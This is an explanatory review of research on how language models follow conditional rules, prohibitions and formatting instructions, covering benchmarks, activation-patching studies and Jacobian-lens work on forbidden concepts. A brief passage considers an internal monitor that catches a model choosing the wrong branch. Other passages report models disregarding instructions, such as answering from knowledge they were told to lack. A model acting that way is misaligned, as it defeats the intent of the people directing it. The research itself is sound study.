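The researchers replaced each rule's conclusion with a false one, so that a model couldn't give the expected answer from memory. In one task, models sorted harmful text into six categories. GPT-4o gave the rule's answer 99.7% of the time when the rule was true and 8.2% of the time when it was false. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the false rules every time. High scores with true rules are therefore weak evidence of obedience, especially in a capable model. The shop's model might likewise send refund requests to billing without any rule, so a rule that sends them to the warehouse would be a better test.

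### If-then rules in real instructions

Commercial prompts mix their conditional rules with many others. In *AGENTIF*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) collected the system prompts of 50 real agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools, and wrote requests to go with the prompts. This gave them 707 instructions, averaging 1,723 words and about 12 requirements each. The 15 models they tested met between 46% and 60% of the plain requirements but only 24% to 42% of the conditional ones. GPT-4o, for example, scored 58% and 35%.

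The condition explains only part of this difference. Qi and colleagues took the conditional rules that four models had broken and removed the condition, so that "if X, do Y" became "do Y". If the model then did Y, they concluded that it had misjudged the condition the first time. This was the case in more than 30% of the failures. In the rest, the model still failed to do Y, so Y itself must have been difficult.

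Conditional rules were no harder than direct commands in a later test of more capable models. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 leading models on programming tasks with 25 to 35 rules, found in the system prompt, project files and elsewhere. The models followed 79.7% of the conditional rules, such as one to run a check whenever a configuration changes, and 76.0% of the plain commands and prohibitions. The two benchmarks use different tasks and rules, so the contrast doesn't prove that newer models are better at judging whether a condition is met.

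Huang and colleagues also checked whether the models would have done what a rule required without being given it. They reran tasks with a rule removed and used the results, along with earlier human judgements, to label the rules that went against the models' default behavior. Every model did worse on those rules, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate, at 78.6% on those rules and 85.9% on all rules.

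These figures are approximate, because another model, GPT-5.2, helped to decide 87% of the verdicts. On a small sample, GPT-5.2 and a different model used as the judge agreed only 62% of the time. But the pattern doesn't depend entirely on the judge, because the gap between all rules and those that went against habit was larger, at 13 points, among the rules that a program could check.

Neither benchmark can detect a model that applies a rule too often. Both leave a conditional rule out of the score when its condition doesn't hold, so a model that sent every message to billing would get full marks for the refund rule.

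### Acting when the condition no longer holds

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests for both kinds of mistake. In its conversations, the user mentions something early on, such as putting a cello in the boot of a taxi, and then talks about other things. When the user later says they have arrived, the model should remind them about the cello. In other versions, something changes in the meantime that makes the reminder unnecessary, and the model should stay silent.

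GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, gave the reminder in 98% of the conversations that called for one, but left it out in only 44% of those that didn't. GPT-4o gave the reminder less often when it was called for (63%), but left it out more often when it wasn't (83%). If the test had included only conversations that called for a reminder, GPT-5.2 would have looked almost perfect. The users in these conversations never asked for a reminder, though, so the results tell us more about whether models offer one unprompted than about whether they follow instructions.

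The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 with explicit requests, which are closer to the shop's rule. One group of conversations contained if-then policies and similar rules, such as doing one thing only after another. When the rule applied, GPT-4.1 acted on it in 99% of cases, but in only 87% when the user asked for something else in the same message, as customers often do. When the rule no longer applied, the model correctly did not act on it in 78% of cases.

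At a false alarm rate of 22%, about 20 of the shop's 90 messages that aren't about refunds would go to billing, twice the number of real refund requests. Most of the shop's messages would be easier to judge than these test cases, though, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately wrote near misses. A question about opening hours is much less likely to set off the refund rule than a message from someone whose refund has already arrived.

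### Dropping a rule late in a conversation

Whether a model keeps following a rule through a long conversation depends partly on whether the rule forbids something or requires it. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compares the two kinds. The worst model, Mistral Large 3, obeyed the prohibitions 73% of the time at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It obeyed the requirements, such as including a status line, at every stage. According to the paper, the requirements last because each reply with a status line serves as an example for the next one. Obeying a prohibition usually leaves nothing in the reply to serve as an example. By that reasoning, the model might stop following the refund rule if no customer mentions a refund for the first twenty turns.

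The wording of the later message matters too. When Zhang and colleagues lengthened their conversations to 100,000 tokens, GPT-4o gave the unrequested reminders in fewer than 40% of cases, down from more than 90% in very short ones. It still answered direct questions about the same facts correctly at least 98% of the time, so it could access the facts but didn't connect them with what the user had just said. Performance on the if-then policies and similar rules stayed at around 90%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the triggering message usually repeating words from the rule. A model may therefore follow a refund rule further into a conversation when customers write "refund" than when they ask for their money back.

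Users also change their rules during a conversation. *StateWise* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, in 240 conversations where the rules changed. The model obeyed 89% of the current rules at the first turn and 65% at the eighth. After a user withdrew a rule, the model still followed it in 11% of turns. Telling the model to write out the current rules before each answer made all of these results worse, because the list was right only 0.3% of the time.

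Keeping track of the rules outside the model looks more promising. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turned the written policies of a simulated airline, shop and telephone company into flow charts. After each customer message, a second copy of GPT 5.4 checked how far the case had progressed and told the agent what to do next. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62% on average, and from 19% to 61% for the telephone company, whose policies had the most steps.

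Checking each step also catches failures that the final result does not show. In an example from *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for regulated customer service, two agents file the same dispute about an unauthorised bank payment, but only one gives the customer a notice that the case requires. The bank's records of the dispute would look the same for both agents.

### How a model tests the condition

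None of these tests shows whether a model that sent a refund request to support misread the message or mixed up the branches. Thavarasa and Sukumar looked for these two steps, reading the input and choosing the branch, inside three open models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B). Their main rule was "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". Each prompt contained the rule, eight worked examples and a new number, and the model had to supply the next word.

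They used activation patching, copying the activations at the last position of one prompt into the run of another, one layer at a time. The difficulty is that the condition and the answer normally change together. If the number changes from 7 to 3, the condition becomes false and the answer becomes "cat", so a copied layer that produces "cat" could be carrying either piece of information. The researchers solved this by also swapping the two words in the rule, which gave four prompts:

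| Prompt | Rule | Number | Condition | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | over 5 → dog, otherwise cat | 7 | true | dog |
| New number | over 5 → dog, otherwise cat | 3 | false | cat |
| Swapped words | over 5 → cat, otherwise dog | 7 | true | cat |
| Both changes | over 5 → cat, otherwise dog | 3 | false | dog |

They then copied a layer from each of the other prompts into the original one. If the layer carries only the result of the test, true or false, copying it from the prompt with swapped words changes nothing, because the condition is true in both prompts and the original rule still turns "true" into "dog". Copying it from the prompt with both changes brings in "false", which the original rule turns into "cat", the wrong answer for both prompts. If the layer carries the answer word instead, copying it from the prompt with swapped words produces "cat", and copying it from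 the prompt with both changes produces "dog".

In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, the outcome switched from one pattern to the other between layers 22 and 23. In layers 20 to 22, copying from the prompt with both changes flipped the answer at least 97% of the time, and copying from the prompt with swapped words never did. From layer 23 on, copying from the prompt with swapped words flipped the answer 99% of the time, and copying from the prompt with both changes never did. Changing the activations at the number's position had its largest effect earlier, around layers 14 and 15, and no effect by layer 20. The model therefore seems to test the condition at the number's position, pass the result to the end of the prompt, and only then turn it into a word.

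Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated this in English, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil and Sinhala, which gave 18 combinations of model and language. They decided in advance what would count as an isolated test of the condition. They used the layer where copying from the prompt with the new number had the most effect. At that layer, copying from the prompt with both changes had to flip the answer at least 60% of the time, and copying from the prompt with swapped words at most 20%. Seventeen of the 18 combinations met this standard. The exception was Qwen3-8B in Tamil, where copying from the prompt with both changes flipped the answer 57% of the time. It passed at a slightly earlier layer, so it probably failed because of how the layer was chosen, not because of the language.

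The result also held in Gemma-3-4B for other conditions, such as whether a letter is a vowel, and for the answer words "block" and "allow", which real policies might use. The middle layers may carry something about the number rather than the result of the test, since 7 makes the condition true and 3 makes it false. But changing the activations along a single true-or-false direction produced 67% of the full effect, compared with 3% for a random direction, which suggests that these layers carry the result. Copying activations between rules with different thresholds would settle the question, because the same number could pass one test and fail the other, but the researchers didn't try it.

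### No general switch for choosing the branch

The second step, turning "true" or "false" into the right word, was harder to isolate. Thavarasa and Sukumar trained a program to find a direction in the activations that controls this step, much as Minder and colleagues did for the choice between context and memory. In all three models, changing the activations along this direction switched "dog" and "cat" in every test item. A general switch between branches should also work for other words, but on a rule with "fox" and "owl", the same direction changed the answer at most 1.3% of the time.

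The direction did carry over to other languages. In Gemma-3-4B, the direction found with English prompts worked at least 97% of the time with Tamil and Chinese prompts, as long as the answers were still "dog" and "cat". It is therefore tied to the answer words, not the language of the rule. Training on two pairs of words at once, "dog" and "cat" and "block" and "allow", didn't produce a general switch either. The resulting direction worked on both pairs but failed on "fox" and "owl". It worked up to 46% of the time on "flag" and "approve", which are similar in meaning to "block" and "allow".

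Without the test on new words, the researchers would have concluded that all three models had a general switch. One could still exist in a more complicated form than the directions they searched for. But their failure to find one suggests that someone who adjusts a model's activations to make it refuse certain requests can't assume the adjustment will still work when the rule uses the word "decline".

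The condition may be more useful for monitoring. Because its result appears several layers before the answer, a monitor could in principle compare the two and detect a model that recognised a refund request but chose the wrong branch. This experiment doesn't show that such a monitor would work, because the researchers analysed only items where the model answered all four prompts correctly and so didn't learn what happens when a model fails.

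The shop's rule is also much harder than the ones in the experiment. Deciding whether a long, angry message asks for a refund takes more than comparing a digit with 5, and the reply is usually longer than a word or two. The models tested have between 4 and 12 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may work differently. Each prompt in the experiment also included eight worked examples, so a model could have learned from them which word goes with which numbers without relying on the written rule. A shop's prompt may state the rule once and give no examples.

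## What happens inside a model told not to think about something?

An instruction such as "do not think about our competitor" has to name what it forbids. The competitor might never have come up otherwise, but the instruction puts the name in the prompt, and the model computes activations for it as it does for every other word. Psychologists have known since 1987 that telling people not to think of a white bear can make them think of it more, an effect called ironic rebound. One explanation is that people have to keep checking whether they are thinking of the bear, and each check brings it back to mind.

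A reply that never mentions the competitor doesn't show whether something similar happens in a language model. Researchers have therefore looked for the forbidden concept in the model's activations and measured how likely the model is to write the forbidden word.

### Copying a sentence while "thinking" of something else

To look for a concept in the activations, a researcher needs to know what pattern of numbers it produces. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found such patterns for 50 words in Anthropic's Claude models. For "aquariums", he gave a model the prompt "Tell me about aquariums", recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. The result, a concept vector, is the direction in which "aquariums" differs from a typical word. Cosine similarity measures how closely other activations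 point in that direction:

cosine similarity = (activations · concept vector) / (length of activations × length of concept vector)

A value of 1 means that the two point the same way, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

Lindsey then told the models to copy a sentence, such as one about a painting on a wall, and to write nothing else. He also told them either to think about aquariums while writing or not to think about them. He measured the similarity at each token of the copied sentence, which had nothing to do with aquariums. In every model, the similarity was higher after "think" than after "don't think". Even after "don't think", it usually stayed slightly above the level for unrelated words.

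Promising a reward or a punishment for thinking about the word produced a similar gap. Positive and negative statements that only contained the word, such as statements that aquariums do or don't exist, produced a much smaller gap or none. The models' activations therefore respond to what the prompt asks for, not just to a "no" or a "don't". In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the similarity fell back to the level for unrelated words by the last layer, so the concept had almost no effect on what the model wrote.

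In July 2026, other researchers repeated the experiment on 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. They found the gap in every model, with no clear trend in its size as the models got larger. After "don't think", the similarity was close to the level for unrelated words, though often slightly above it. The Qwen and Gemma models usually copied the sentence correctly under both instructions.

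The models may not need to monitor and control their own thoughts to produce this effect. Lindsey suggests a simpler mechanism, in which "think about aquariums" marks the tokens of the sentence as worth attending to. Attention would then carry more of the concept to those tokens, and "don't think" would have the opposite effect. The results from the open models fit this explanation, because an effect that appears in a model with under a billion parameters probably doesn't require self-awareness. But neither experiment traced the attention components involved, so the mechanism is still a hypothesis.

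Lindsey's main comparison also doesn't show what effect the prohibition itself has. The prompt "Don't think about aquariums" contains the word "aquariums", but the unrelated words used for comparison don't appear in the prompt. Any representation of aquariums that remains in the model despite the instruction could come from the mention alone.

### Reading words the model doesn't write

A later experiment at Anthropic separated the mention from the prohibition. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method called the Jacobian lens, which turns the activations in a middle layer into a ranked list of words. It works in three steps:

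1. The researchers measure how a tiny change in a layer's activations would change the activations in the final layer, at the same position and at all later ones. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian.
2. They average the table over 1,000 pieces of text, which leaves the effects that hold across many contexts.
3. They multiply the activations they want to read by the averaged table, and turn the result into word scores in the way the model does at its final layer.

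In symbols:

J = average of [ ∂(final activations, here or later) / ∂(activations in this layer) ]

lens = softmax( W · norm( J · activations ) )

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, and W is the model's own matrix for converting final activations into logits. The words at the top of the list are those the activations would tend to make the model output, now or later in the text.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" after being told to concentrate on citrus fruits. Halfway through "crookedly", the top word on the lens's list was "orange" in several layers. When the prompt told the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, the list showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". In the last few layers, the list showed the next piece of the word being copied. Neither fruit nor arithmetic appeared in the output.

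Gurnee and colleagues then varied the instruction, using five to eight phrasings of each kind. They counted how often the concept reached the top of the list in any layer at any copied token. The table shows the pattern for the arithmetic tests and the tests with categories, such as fruit.

| What the prompt says about the concept | How often the concept tops the list |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Almost never |
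| It is irrelevant to this task | Sometimes, but much less than after a bare mention |
| Whatever you do, do not think about it | About as often as after a bare mention |
| Its name, with no instruction | In most trials |
| Concentrate on it while you write | Slightly more often than after a bare mention |

A third test, in which the models silently counted the characters in a line, did not follow this pattern. The researchers suspect the task was too hard and its instructions too unclear.

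Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a forbidden concept as weaker inside the model than a requested one but much stronger than one the prompt never mentioned. The detailed results show that most of this increase over an unmentioned concept comes from naming it. Adding "Do not think about it" hardly changes that effect, while calling the concept irrelevant reduces it.

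A user might therefore do better to write "our competitor is irrelevant to this task" than "do not think about our competitor". The evidence is limited, because the models were copying a sentence, not making a decision that the concept could affect. Some of these phrasings were also tested in the July 2026 experiments on open models, which used concept vectors to measure the results. They gave no more control than "think" and "don't think", so the advantage of "irrelevant" may depend on the model or on how control was measured.

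Anthropic also reports that the words "damn" and "failure" often appeared on the list alongside a forbidden concept, as though Claude were recognising its own lapse. A less striking explanation is that people use such words when they write about failing to suppress a thought, and a model trained on their writing could associate the words with the situation without checking whether it had failed.

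### Rebound compared with what?

Two papers named after the white bear seem to disagree about whether language models show ironic rebound. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, found no consistent sign of it in its full form. They gave Llama-3.1-8B requests such as "Describe an arctic environment", either alone or with an added instruction to include a white bear or not to mention one. They repeated this for 17 concepts, including knives, passwords and self-harm. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to recognise a concept from activations, then scored how clearly the concept was present. The scores came out in this order:

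score(mentioned) > score(forbidden) ≫ score(absent)

This matches the order Anthropic reports. Mistral and Gemma models showed the same order when the prompts described the concept without naming it. Ramnauth and Scassellati would call the effect a full ironic rebound only if the forbidden concept scored higher than the mentioned one.

These scores depend on which tokens the probe reads. When it averaged over all the tokens, including those of the prohibition, the forbidden concept scored high in nearly every layer. When it read only the last token, the prohibition's effect was largest in the first few layers and then faded, while a request to include the concept kept the score high in later layers too. Much of the signal for the forbidden concept may therefore stay at the words that name it and not reach the last token, where the model predicts the next word.

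The prohibitions worked well on the replies themselves. Llama used the concept's name or a listed synonym in 10% of replies when the prompt didn't mention the concept, and in none when the prompt forbade it. But replies were still slightly closer in meaning to the concept when the prompt forbade it than when the prompt didn't mention it, by an average of 0.012 on a measure of similarity. For example, when told not to mention self-harm, the models often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care.

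Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, did report rebound, in nine open models. Their test set, ReboundBench, has 5,000 prompts that introduce a topic, tell the model not to mention a certain word, and add up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The researchers measured the probability that the forbidden word would come next, and compared it with the probability after the longest filler texts:

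rebound = log₂ P(word after this much filler) − average log₂ P(word after the longest fillers)

The unit is the bit, and each additional bit means the word has become twice as likely. Mann and colleagues reason that the prohibition has worn off after the longest fillers, so the word's probability at that point is its natural one. But the effect of having just read the word will have worn off too. If a model tends to repeat recent words, this measure could show a rebound even after a sentence that mentioned the word without forbidding it.

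Mann and colleagues also define a second measure, which compares the prompt with one that leaves out the prohibition. An invented example shows how much the choice of comparison matters.

| Prompt | Probability that the next word is "bear" |
|---|---|
| Doesn't mention a bear | 0.1% |
| Mentions a bear | 2% |
| "Do not mention a bear" | 1% |
| "Do not mention a bear", then a long filler | 0.2% |

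The prohibition makes the word ten times as likely as it is after the prompt that doesn't mention a bear, a rebound of 3.3 bits, and five times as likely as it is after the long filler, a rebound of 2.3 bits. But the word is only half as likely as it is after the plain mention, so that comparison shows no rebound. Mann and colleagues could therefore be right that the word becomes more likely, and Ramnauth and Scassellati could also be right that forbidding a concept doesn't activate it more than mentioning it does.

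The two papers also measured different things in different models. Ramnauth and Scassellati looked at activations and complete replies, while Mann and colleagues looked at the probability of a single word. Some of the nine models in ReboundBench, such as GPT-2 Small, had no instruction tuning, so nobody had trained them to obey a prohibition. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newest, showed little rebound or even the opposite.

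The most useful comparison for someone deciding whether to add a prohibition is with a prompt that never mentions the subject, since that is the alternative. Compared with such a prompt, a prohibition can make the concept more active inside the model and still make the word rarer in its replies, as it did in Llama.

### When the forbidden word is the obvious answer

Prohibitions are harder to follow when the forbidden word is the one the model would otherwise choose. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using 2,500 prompts with one natural answer, such as "The capital of France is". The model had to answer in one word, either freely or with an instruction not to use the natural answer, here "Paris". Rana calculated the word's probability in the free version, P₀, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the prohibition. The following formula fits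 the results:

P(forbidden word appears) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

It gives about 5% for a word the model would almost never have chosen and about 45% for one it would almost certainly have chosen. The observed rates were similar, at 5% for words with a P₀ below 0.2 and 44% for words with a P₀ of at least 0.8. Individual prompts varied widely around these averages.

Naming a forbidden word can make a model more likely to produce it, a popular explanation for such failures that fits only a minority of them. Rana compared the word's probability without the prohibition (P₀) and with it (P₁). The prohibition raised the probability in 27% of the prompts where the model's top answer broke the rule and in 13% of those where it didn't, or about 16% of all prompts. In the other failures, it lowered the probability too little or left it unchanged.

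When the model failed on a word that had been unlikely to begin with, the prohibition had typically backfired. Among the 1,004 prompts with a P₀ below 0.2, the model's top answer broke the rule in only 62, and in those the prohibition had raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average. These low-P₀ prompts are the closest to telling a model not to mention a competitor it had no reason to mention.

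Attention did not explain the failures. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of the failures, but also in 93% of the successes. The first version of Rana's paper did not include a check of how often its proposed signs of failure also appeared when the model obeyed.

Among prompts with a P₀ of at least 0.8, failures and successes looked almost the same without the prohibition. With it, the word's final probability was 0.86 in the failures and 0.22 in the successes, and the two groups separated only in the last six of the model's 28 layers. Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, since a word has to be likely to become the top answer. In the final layer, attention lowered the word's logit by 0.8 in the failures and 1.2 in the successes. The feed-forward network, the part of a layer that processes each position separately, raised it by 12.4 in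 the failures and 9.7 in the successes.

To test whether these layers affect the answer, Rana used activation patching, copying late-layer activations from the run without the prohibition into the run with it. This made the forbidden word more likely, by up to 0.38, in cases where the prohibition had worked, because it undid the suppression. Where the prohibition had failed, patching made the word less likely, by up to 0.15, so the late layers had favoured the word more with the prohibition than without it. This is direct evidence that naming a word can sometimes promote it. The experiment covers one small model and one-word answers, and a longer reply would give the model more ways to avoid the word.

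### Does a prohibition make a model endorse the forbidden act?

A more alarming claim is that prohibiting an act can make a model approve of it. The evidence comes from *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), which gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman who can't afford surgery for his daughter has the chance to rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree with either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". The paper counted disagreement with the second statement as support for the robbery.

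By this measure, the four smallest open models supported the proposed acts 24% of the time when the statement used "should" and 77% of the time when it used "should not". *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), a related audit, reports 29% and 80% for small open models and concludes that these models respond to the words "rob the store" and overlook the "not".

The 77% figure means the models agreed with "should not" only 23% of the time, almost exactly as often as they agreed with "should". They rejected most statements under either wording. This is a serious inconsistency, but a habit of answering "disagree" would produce it even if "should not" never made the act more attractive.

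Human readers checked 198 of the responses and found that the measure exaggerated support for the acts. Of 102 responses that it counted as support, 39 didn't support the act, and in 25 of those the reasoning opposed it. Based on the readers' judgements, support across all the models was 34% for "should" and 26% for "should not". It was 42% for a more complicated negative wording, but that version changed more than the "not".

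The statements were also opinions to assess, and Elkins and Chun point out that they didn't test whether the inconsistency extends to instructions. Their results are a good reason to ask a model's opinion in more than one way, but they don't show that telling a model "do not approve this loan" makes approval more likely.

### Why an active concept isn't proof of disobedience

A forbidden concept may be active because the model needs it to obey. Gurnee and colleagues showed this with sentences that imply something without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country the sentence described or a country it did not describe. Then they removed the Jacobian lens direction for "France" from the activations.

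Removing the direction for France from layers around the middle of the model hardly affected the model's ability to name France. But when the model had to avoid France, it failed about five times as often as before. Removing the direction for another concept of the same kind, such as a different country, had a much smaller effect. The model was apparently using its representation of France to rule France out. In later layers, removing the direction made the model less likely to say "France" whether it was told to name France or avoid it, which suggests that activity there is closer to a plan to say the word.

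The same concept can therefore help the model obey at one depth and disobey at another. If a researcher found the concept "our competitor" active in the middle layers while the model wrote a product description, they wouldn't know whether it was shaping the description or keeping the name out. Ramnauth and Scassellati acknowledge that their results can't show which role a concept plays, because they measured its presence without changing it.

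Finding nothing with the lens doesn't prove that the model obeyed, either. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. Claude supplied one, but the word "adjective" appeared among the lens's top words only when they asked which part of speech came next. A model can use a property of a text without representing the property's name in a form that the lens detects, so a loan decision could depend on gender even if "woman" never appeared among the top words.

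An instruction can change what the lens shows while leaving the rest of the model's representation almost untouched. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was written in Python, "python" rose sharply in the lens. But the instruction barely changed the output of a probe they had trained to recognise real Python code from the activations that the lens doesn't capture. Tests of verb tense, part of speech and capital letters gave similar results. A request such as "imagine that you never saw the applicant's gender" may likewise change what a model is ready to say about gender without changing how it represents the application, but none of these experiments tested that on a decision about a person.

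To find out whether an active concept affects an answer, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. They used this method to find the direction that selects between context and memory, and the layers that test the condition of an if-then rule. Removing one direction may still leave other traces of the same information. The bank employee can avoid this problem by using a blind baseline.

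## Does a good instruction-following score predict obedience here?

Tests of instruction-following mostly check what a reply looks like, and a model can pass every check while basing its answer on something the user ruled out. A bank therefore can't rely on a high score to show that a model will obey "ignore the applicant's gender". Scores are easy to look up, though, and few users will measure a model's distance from a blind baseline instead.

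### What the standard tests check

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval, a widely used test, in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more instructions that a program can check without a human or AI grader. There are 25 kinds of instruction, such as writing at least a certain number of words, avoiding certain words, using no commas, or ending with an exact phrase. For example, one prompt is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, with an instruction to answer in fewer than 487 words.

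IFEval reports the share of instructions a model follows and the share of prompts in which it follows every instruction. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 83.6% on instructions and 76.9% on prompts. Even a simple check can wrongly fail a reply, for example when the model adds the required postscript but puts it in bold, so the text no longer matches exactly. IFEval also has a loose score, which repeats each check after removing formatting marks, the first line, the last line, or some combination of these. A reply that opens with "Sure, here it is:" can then pass, but so can one that was over its word limit until a line was removed.

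Leading models now score above 90% on IFEval, which leaves little room to tell them apart. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) gives results for 66 models on four benchmarks, and IFEval had the narrowest spread, from 56.7% to 95.1%. IFBench, a harder successor, has 58 new kinds of constraint, such as not starting consecutive words with the same letter or putting a keyword in an exact position. The table shows scores that Alibaba Cloud and Qwen, Alibaba's model developer, published for models from around the start of 2026.

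| Model | IFEval (%) | IFBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.0 | 76.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.8 | 75.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 70.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.9 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.8 | 59.2 |

On both tests, a 4-billion-parameter model scores about the same as Claude Opus 4.5, a far more capable system. Ai2 (2026), the research institute that created IFBench, reports a similar mismatch for later models. Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 59% on IFBench in May 2026, although it was near the top of a broader index of ability. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* lists xAI's Grok 4.3 highest, at 83.3%.

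*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) is an even harder benchmark. It spreads one to three IFBench constraints over a conversation with four to ten user turns and checks whether the last reply meets all of them. It includes only tasks that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least once in eight attempts. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of the tasks, and the average was 25.1%. In one task, the last word of each sentence in a poem had to become the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 failed because it ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light".

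A second part of ComplexIF tests instructions that a program can't check, such as keeping a persona or writing for a particular audience. Three language models grade the replies. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, meeting every requirement in 76.5% of the tasks, while the weakest model did so in 53.0%.

### Checking a reply and checking what it depends on

All these tests score the text of the reply, whether a program or a model does the scoring. One reply is enough to check "no commas", but checking "ignore gender" also requires comparing it with the reply to the blind application. The one-word reply "Approved" has no commas, stays under any reasonable word limit and doesn't mention gender, so it would pass all three checks even if the model had approved the loan because the applicant was a man.

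Graders who understand the text can't solve this problem. In one ComplexIF task, the system prompt tells the model that its knowledge of social media trends ends in early 2023, and that it should admit this if a user asks about later trends. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed because it confidently described what was working in June 2024. If it had admitted the limit and then given the same advice, it would have met that requirement while still using knowledge it was supposed not to have.

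The two kinds of instruction also require different skills. A model has to plan its wording to put a keyword in an exact position, but it has to cancel the effect of something it has read to ignore gender. A model that miscounts its words could still be very good at ignoring gender, so a low IFEval score doesn't prove disobedience either.

### When the obedient answer goes against habit

A model may know how to do a task and still fail to change its answer when told to. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, tested this by giving Qwen3.5 models the same input with two different instructions. The ordinary instruction asked for the correct option in a multiple-choice question, the true sentiment of a text, or the answer to a maths problem. The unusual one asked for an incorrect option, the opposite sentiment, or twice the answer. They then calculated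 how often a model kept giving the ordinary answer:

failure rate = (items with the ordinary right answer under both instructions) / (items with the right answer under the ordinary instruction)

The failure rate covers only items the model could solve under the ordinary instruction, because a model that can't do the task will seldom give the ordinary right answer and can therefore look obedient. On one set of maths problems, the 2-billion-parameter model gave the ordinary answer only 3.7% of the time when told to double it. But it could solve only 5.9% of the problems under the ordinary instruction, and its failure rate on those was 21.5%.

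The table shows results for reading comprehension and film reviews, averaged over three wordings of each instruction, next to the IFEval scores that Qwen published for the three larger models.

| Parameters | IFEval (%) | Reading: correct (%) | Reading: failure rate (%) | Reviews: correct (%) | Reviews: failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | – | 70 | 96 | 82 | 94 |
| 2 billion | – | 81 | 98 | 85 | 84 |
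| 4 billion | 89.8 | 91 | 81 | 89 | 37 |
| 9 billion | 91.5 | 93 | 25 | 90 | 50 |
| 27 billion | 95.0 | 95 | 4 | 92 | 9 |

The smallest models could do both tasks but almost always ignored the request for a wrong answer. Larger models were much more obedient, though the improvement wasn't steady. On the maths problems just mentioned, the failure rate rose from 5% for the 9-billion-parameter model to 18% for the largest.

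A buyer comparing IFEval scores would have had little warning of these differences. The 27-billion model scores about 5 points higher on IFEval than the 4-billion model, but its failure rate on reading comprehension is 77 points lower. The 4-billion model did better on science questions, failing 36% of the time on one set, so the size of the problem also depends on the task. A failure rate of 25% on reading comprehension isn't good evidence of obedience, because a model that picked one of the four options at random would have the same rate.

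Part of the contrast may come from how Farajidizaji and Raina ran the models. They switched off reasoning, and on the reading and review tasks they used only the scores for the first token of the answer, so the model had to find the right option and reject it without first writing out any reasoning. Qwen's published IFEval scores may come from models that could reason before answering.

*Inverse IFEval* covers a wider range of requests that go against a model's training, with 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese. In one question, the model must give ten pieces of fitness advice without using a list or separate paragraphs. In another, it must answer ten easy questions but get only five right. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0% on the English questions that called for deliberate mistakes, while OpenAI's o3-mini scored 94%.

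Some models ranked very differently on IFEval and Inverse IFEval. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, which has no reasoning stage, came 5th on IFEval and 15th on Inverse IFEval. Three reasoning models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked near the top of both. But not every Inverse IFEval question tests obedience. One type is a multiple-choice question where every option is wrong and nothing in the prompt tells the model to say so. Models did worst on this type, which depends more on judgement than on following an instruction.

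The question type closest to "answer only from this document" gives the model a document that contradicts known facts. Claude 4 Opus scored highest on these questions in English, with 85%, although it came seventh on the English test overall. So even on a test of unusual instructions, the model with the best overall score may not be the best at answering only from a supplied document.

More recent evidence shows much less change in the rankings. All 12 models in Harness-IF did worse on programming rules that went against their defaults, as the section on if-then rules described. But when Huang and colleagues ranked the models on those rules alone, the top model stayed the same and only three pairs of adjacent models swapped places. Conflicting defaults may therefore make leading models less accurate without greatly changing which one is best. However, these were ordinary programming rules,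 whereas many Inverse IFEval questions are deliberately odd.

### Do instructions govern the reasoning too?

Someone who tells a reasoning model to ignore gender probably wants it to leave gender out of both its verdict and its reasoning trace, the text it writes before answering. It is easier to test whether the trace follows simpler instructions, such as to use no commas.

Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, paired 300 maths and science questions with six kinds of rule for the reasoning:

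- use a particular language
- stay under a word limit
- end with a disclaimer
- use JSON, a structured data format
- write only in capitals
- use no commas

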